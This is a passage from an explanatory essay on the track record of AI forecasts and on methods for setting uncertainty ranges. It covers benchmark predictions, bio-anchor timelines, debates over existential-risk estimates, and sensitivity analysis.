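Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year did much better. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the June 2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a lower score a 41% chance. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. He had slightly overestimated the MATH score and underestimated the MMLU score, as a forecaster with sensible ranges should expect to do.

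Other forecasters repeated the 2021 mistake of underestimating AI's test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 forecasters from 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on general questions. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI's scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* A later panel run by the institute also underestimated AI on a difficult coding test. The median expert expected a score of 14%, and a model later scored 33%.

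Experts have sometimes forecast specific milestones well. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would manage various tasks, including writing a high-school history essay. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only one outcome, for the video game Angry Birds, had fallen outside their 90% ranges, but a second survey in 2022 made this record less impressive. Wide ranges are also more likely to include the actual outcome.

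### Test scores and effects in the world

A survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 asked 421 people about both test scores and wider effects. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column of the table divides the actual change by the expected change, which is the pace measure from *AI 2027*.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual change as a share of expected |
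|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
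| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

The forecasts were very close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Their largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because forecasters knew that scores on earlier benchmarks had surprised people by shooting up once they began to climb.

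The two questions about wider effects produced the largest errors, in opposite directions. Revenue grew more than twice as much as expected, and public concern hardly grew. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from there. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion, and the same growth from that value would give about $22 billion, which removes a little under half of the error. The rest arose because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

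Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. One way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. The squares are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, and the outcomes depended on how one company applied its own rules.

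This survey gives some support to the idea that people forecast test scores better than real-world effects. Tests have a fixed scale and published past scores, while revenue and public opinion also depend on prices, competitors and the news. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that people underestimate scores and overestimate effects. Simon, and Hinton in his forecast about radiologists, expected change too soon, but the people in this survey, most of whom expected very rapid AI progress, still underestimated how much customers would spend.

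### What the record leaves out

Most forecasts that can be scored looked only a few years ahead. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy 2023). The questions that resolve first tend to be about benchmarks and spending. Accuracy on those questions is poor evidence of accuracy about human-level AI, which may depend on abilities that no benchmark measures.

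The long-range forecasts that people remember aren't a fair sample either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' collection came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists, and 23 from one series of interviews. AI Impacts found that people who volunteered predictions in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Striking quotations also get repeated even when their sources are unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, giving it as "Ronald".

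Forecasts in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists were less dramatic. Of the respondents, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of these forecasts hadn't yet proved wrong. The 50 years ran out in 2022 without such a machine, so most of the forecasts have now failed, though far less badly than Simon's.

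The largest recent claims are still unresolved. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, and only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, which is a reason to doubt the 1% forecast but doesn't test it directly.

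Short-term results may not settle disagreements about the long term. In the 2025 survey, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, but they were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that a person could also expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks are good evidence of how close it is. Another year of benchmark scores wouldn't settle that disagreement, because both sides could predict the same scores.

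## Deciding how uncertain to be

Past AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so adding a few years to a date doesn't make it safer. A forecaster who doubts a comparison can widen the range around the resulting estimate, move the centre of that range, or drop the comparison, depending on what is wrong with it.

### Widening, moving and dropping

Suppose someone weighs a suitcase. If the scale's readings vary by a kilogram each time, the person should give a wider range for the weight. If the scale showed two kilograms when empty, the person should subtract two kilograms from the reading. Widening the range instead would be a poor fix, because it would treat weights above the reading as just as likely as weights below it. If the device measures temperature rather than weight, the person should ignore the reading.

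A comparison used to forecast AI can rest on a measurement that is uncertain, biased or irrelevant. Carlsmith didn't know whether the average neuron fires once a second or once every ten seconds, so he was right to widen his range to cover both. Cotra's estimate of how fast methods improve needed a different central value, because her main source measured progress on an easy task. The brain's power use of 20 watts is irrelevant, because nobody would have a reason to change their AGI forecast if it turned out to be 200 watts. Forecasters can test any comparison by imagining a tenfold change in the measurement and asking whether their forecast date should move.

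Someone who only widens the range around an irrelevant number still lets that number set the middle of the forecast.

### Whether humility requires an anchor

Humbali, a character in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes this mistake. He treats Moravec's date of 2010 as the only base rate available and says that anyone unsure when AGI will arrive should centre their forecast on it. He later switches to an estimate that evolution used 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. He admits that this figure might be wrong too, but says an unknown error could go either way, so he would widen the range and keep 10⁴³ in the middle.

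Yudkowsky replies that designing AI is too different from evolution for one to provide a base rate for the other. As in his debate with Hanson, he doesn't say how to measure similarity, so a critic could use the same reply to reject any comparison.

His point that researchers keep finding methods that need less computation is more useful, because it shows which way the estimate was likely to be wrong. In 2006 anyone could have predicted that researchers would find a method that needed less computation than rerunning evolution, even though very few could have predicted that they would come to rely on gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The estimate of 10⁴³ was therefore much more likely to be too high than too low, and a forecaster should have lowered it.

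The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy reasonably objects that in 1988 the same argument would have implied that Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed was too high, so AI would arrive before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, but answers that the date also depended on how quickly researchers learned to build AI, which nobody could measure. That answer is right, but it limits his argument. A forecaster who knows that one input is too high can tell which way to move the date only if the other inputs aren't wrong in the opposite direction. Moravec's estimate did have such an error, because it left out the computation needed for training.

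Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050, so his probability is concentrated in fewer years than Cotra's. Humbali also makes the more mathematical argument that doubt should spread this probability over more years, which would move the median later.

Yudkowsky tests this with a much more spread-out forecast. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about 50,000 more. If the chance is the same every year, a median that far away implies a 98.6% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that this would be overconfident, which shows that a forecast spread over a huge span of time can still imply a very strong claim about the next century.

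This argument refutes the idea that 2050, or any other date, is the neutral choice for a modest person. It doesn't support an earlier date, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. Unlike Humbali, he says which way he corrects his forecasts and why. He moves his own dates somewhat later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to transform the world.

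Yudkowsky would drop biological comparisons entirely, and he uses a joke to explain why. Suppose the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Someone guesses that it now takes an IQ of 200 and that the cleverest person has 190, and calculates that the danger begins in 15 years. Even if the rate were exactly right, the date would be worthless because the 200 is made up. Averaging five guesses made in different ways wouldn't help. He thinks Cotra's alternative calculations had the same fault, and that presenting so many of them probably made readers trust the result more.

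The joke applies only partly to Cotra's forecast. Like the 200, her estimate of the computation required is still untested. But researchers can measure growth in computing power and efficiency, and AI has improved roughly in step with both since 2020. A forecaster can keep Cotra's treatment of that growth and use a very wide range for the computation required.

### What a rough estimate can rule out

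Karnofsky accepts that Cotra's method leaves out factors that almost certainly matter. He contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best guess. He uses Cotra's method to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Probabilities he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
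| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges are wide, but they exclude some common opinions. Someone who thinks transformative AI has almost no chance of arriving this century would have to explain why it won't arrive even after decades of abundant computing power.

Karnofsky also moved the centre of his forecast. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, and on most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. This is a weaker reason for an adjustment than a known bias in the data, since the size of a claim doesn't show whether the calculation is too high or too low. But he gives the size of the adjustment, so readers who disagree can undo it.

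His limits also depend on Cotra's inputs. He had little sympathy for probabilities above 50% by 2036, partly because he thought developers would struggle to afford training on long tasks by then. At the growth rate measured since, effective compute would pass Cotra's median for long-horizon training in about 2035. That part of his argument is now much weaker, but he also thought 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data.

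Cotra published conservative and aggressive settings as well as her best guess. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a median of 2090 and a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 for her conservative settings, 2050 and 18% for her best guess, and 2040 and 45% for her aggressive settings. Two years later she adopted 2040 as her own median, which was at the edge of her earlier range of medians.

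The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue objects that Yudkowsky can't call Cotra's date predictably too late while denying that it is even a rough upper limit, because if he doubts that her method would work at all, he has no grounds for saying which way her date is wrong. Yudkowsky partly accepts this objection and separates two claims. He thinks the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and he expects AGI sooner for other reasons. Anyone who rejects a comparison needs such separate reasons to prefer an earlier or later date.

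### Whether uncertainty is a reason to expect safety

Some people respond to uncertainty about AI by giving up on specific predictions. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means considering every specific scenario unlikely, including human extinction. He adds that disaster is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, so people who spend a long time imagining the future tend to become too pessimistic.

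Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, uses that name for the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". His main example is a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring. He then tries three ways of getting from Cowen's uncertainty to a low risk.

One way to decide how uncertain to be is to use a base rate. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests that the risk from AI is near 0%. Alexander responds with a different reference class, the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100%. Neither class is good evidence until someone gives a reason to think the same causes apply to AI, so Alexander's comparison is a reason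 to reject the low estimate but not to accept the high one.

Another approach is to count scenarios, but the answer depends on how people divide them. If the starship could do a hundred different things and only one of them kills everybody, counting gives a 1% risk. But "the aliens want to study us" could be one scenario or fifty, and dividing it further doesn't make the ship safer.

The last is to treat an unproven danger as having no chance of happening. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence gave little reason to think it wasn't spreading that way.

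Alexander's rule for total ignorance, which is to give a statement a 50% probability, has the same problem he found with counting scenarios. If all we know about a ball is that it is red, blue or green, giving each colour 50% makes the total 150%. Someone who knows nothing still has to choose how to divide the possibilities before assigning probabilities. Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction comes from thinking about AI, not from ignorance.

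A reader discussing *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* suggested that real uncertainty about safety would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That is fairer than using uncertainty to reassure everyone, but it assumes, as Humbali did about 2050, that there is a middle for both groups to move towards.

Cowen's essay is more careful than the fallacy in some respects. He supports research on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He also argues that a period of slow change is ending whether or not AI development continues, that intelligence could help with other dangers, and that stopping would leave the lead to China. These arguments don't depend on agnosticism, and people can judge them on their merits. But he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, the kind of long-range prediction he says nobody can make.

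The same mistake can affect forecasts of dates. Astral Codex Ten describes critics who noticed that Cotra's model was imperfect and concluded that they could keep expecting things to stay normal. The model's largest known error turned out to make its predicted date too late. A flaw in a forecast of change is a reason to trust its estimate less, but it is a reason to expect no change only if the flaw made change look too likely.

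### When a probability is too weak for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think governments shouldn't use estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI to justify costly restrictions, because a government owes the public an explanation that reasonable people could accept. They don't object to researchers or companies making these estimates.

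They look for such an explanation in past cases, theory and personal judgment. Past cases don't supply one, because no past event closely resembles losing control of an AI more intelligent than people. Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer large ones should be. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median was 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

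A good track record isn't enough to decide which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under squared-error scoring, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

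This is a strong argument about rare events, but it doesn't apply to all AI forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 40% on every question, another says 60%, and the true chance is always 40%. After about 65 independent questions, the better forecaster would have a 95% chance of scoring higher. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects for much the same reason, provided the questions have clear answers.

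Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is less even-handed than their criticism. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and that help "even if the risk is negligible". One reader of the essay replied that such policies should also work if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report serious accidents might be worthwhile in either case. A ban on training larger models might be justified if the risk were 10%, but not if it were 0.01%, so a government considering a ban has to judge the size of the risk. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the danger, which is a confident claim about a subject they consider too uncertain for numerical estimates.

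They reply in advance that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government that took it as evidence would be assuming a danger doesn't exist because no one has proven it.

### Working out a range

A simple calculation shows how much each uncertain input matters to a forecast date. It divides the orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed by the orders gained each year, as in the calculation from 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude and that effective compute grows by 0.4 to 1.1 orders a year, or about 2.5-fold to 12.6-fold.

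| What varies | Shortest wait | Wait at the midpoints | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap, with growth fixed at 0.75 | 12 years | 16 years | 20 years |
| Growth, with the gap fixed at 12 | 11 years | 16 years | 30 years |
| Both | 8 years | 16 years | 38 years |

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how far the answer moves. Uncertainty about growth changes the wait by 19 years and uncertainty about the gap changes it by 8, so a forecaster with time to study only one should study growth. Halving the range for growth would narrow the bottom row to between 10 and 26 years, while halving the range for the gap would leave it between 10 and 34. Growth is also easier to study, because researchers can measure it every year but can't measure the gap until AI has crossed it.

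The ranking of the inputs depends on the ranges the forecaster enters. The medians of Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 5 to 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Varying only this gap gives a wait of 7 to 24 years, so the two inputs matter almost equally. If the forecaster was overconfident about one input, a sensitivity analysis can therefore mislead by making that input seem not to matter.

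### Using distributions for inputs

The longest and shortest waits overstate the uncertainty in one way, because each occurs only if both inputs are at their limits. Giving each input a probability distribution is better. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two inputs are unrelated, the median wait is still 16 years, and the wait has an 80% chance of being between 11 and 26 years.

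The inputs may be related. If a hard problem means both a large gap and slow progress, the 80% range could widen to 9–31 years. If a large gap instead attracts more investment and speeds up growth, the range could narrow to 14–20 years. The forecaster has to say which relationship is plausible, because it can't be inferred from the inputs' separate ranges.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn says that Cotra's fixed halving times for the price of computation and for the computation a task requires should ideally be distributions that change over time. His own version of the model also used fixed values, so he used his judgment to add some uncertainty afterwards. Changes over time can matter a great deal. For example, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 16 years to close if growth stays at 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, but 25 years if growth falls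 to 0.3 after the first ten years.

Distributions also affect how a forecaster reports a small risk. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs could vary by several orders of magnitude. He estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. But a typical value can be a poor guide to a decision. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1%, but the chance that the event happens is the ordinary average, 5.05%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the 5.05% and also report the two possibilities behind it.

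A probability distribution over the inputs doesn't cover the chance that the whole calculation is wrong. The forecaster can set aside some probability for that, but has to say what would happen instead, because that determines which way the forecast moves. Suppose the forecaster sets aside 20%. If the main worry is that more computing power will stop helping, the 20% goes to long waits, and the median moves from 16 years to about 18. If the main worry is that someone will find a method that needs much less computing power, the 20% goes to short waits, and the median moves to about 14.

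### Combining comparisons

Comparisons that point to the same date may share the same error, so their agreement can be less convincing than it seems. Five of Cotra's six anchors use her estimate of how fast the brain computes. If that estimate is ten times too high, all five are too high.

The size of the problem depends on how closely the errors are related. If *n* estimates of the same quantity each have a typical error of *s*, the typical error of their average is

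*s* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Suppose five estimates each have a typical error of 2 orders of magnitude. If their errors are unrelated, averaging cuts the error to 0.9. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging cuts it only to 1.8, so the other four estimates add very little to the first. A forecaster can look for correlated errors by listing each comparison's inputs and marking any that appear more than once.

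Averaging is also the wrong method when comparisons describe different possible worlds. Suppose one comparison implies that AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP, another implies 10³⁶, and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be right. Averaging the exponents gives 10³³, which neither comparison supports. Putting half the probability near each figure is better. Cotra weighted her anchors this way, so her forecast kept the disagreement between them.

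A forecaster who would reject a comparison on its own shouldn't give it a small weight for the sake of balance. Even a 10% weight on a comparison that implies a date centuries away can move the median forecast several years later.

### Saying what would change the forecast

A forecaster should write down which findings would change the estimate, and by how much, before seeing them, so that others can check the revision. In the illustrative calculation, the gap starts at 12 orders of magnitude and growth at 0.75 orders a year, so 10.5 orders should remain after two years. The remaining wait is then 14 years if growth has held steady, or 21 years if it has fallen to 0.5 orders a year and seems likely to stay there.

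Some findings should lead forecasters to change their method as well as their numbers. For example, if models stopped improving while effective compute kept growing, the calculation would no longer describe how AI progresses, and forecasters should drop it instead of entering a slower rate.

Yudkowsky says that a model solid enough to suggest a year like 2050 should also make bold predictions about the near future. The Open Philanthropy character replies that making a very wide forecast doesn't mean claiming to know that much. The reply is fair, but even a wide forecast depends on assumptions about the next few years, such as how fast training runs will grow. Publishing those assumptions lets other people check them long before the forecast date.

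The forecast also needs a review date, which should depend on how fast the input that affects it most can change. Cotra's growth rates were out of date within five years, so an annual review makes sense for a forecast like hers. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will be able to time AGI more than about two years ahead, and recommends plans that don't depend on a longer warning. If he is right, a company or government that needs five years to prepare can't wait for the forecast to become precise.
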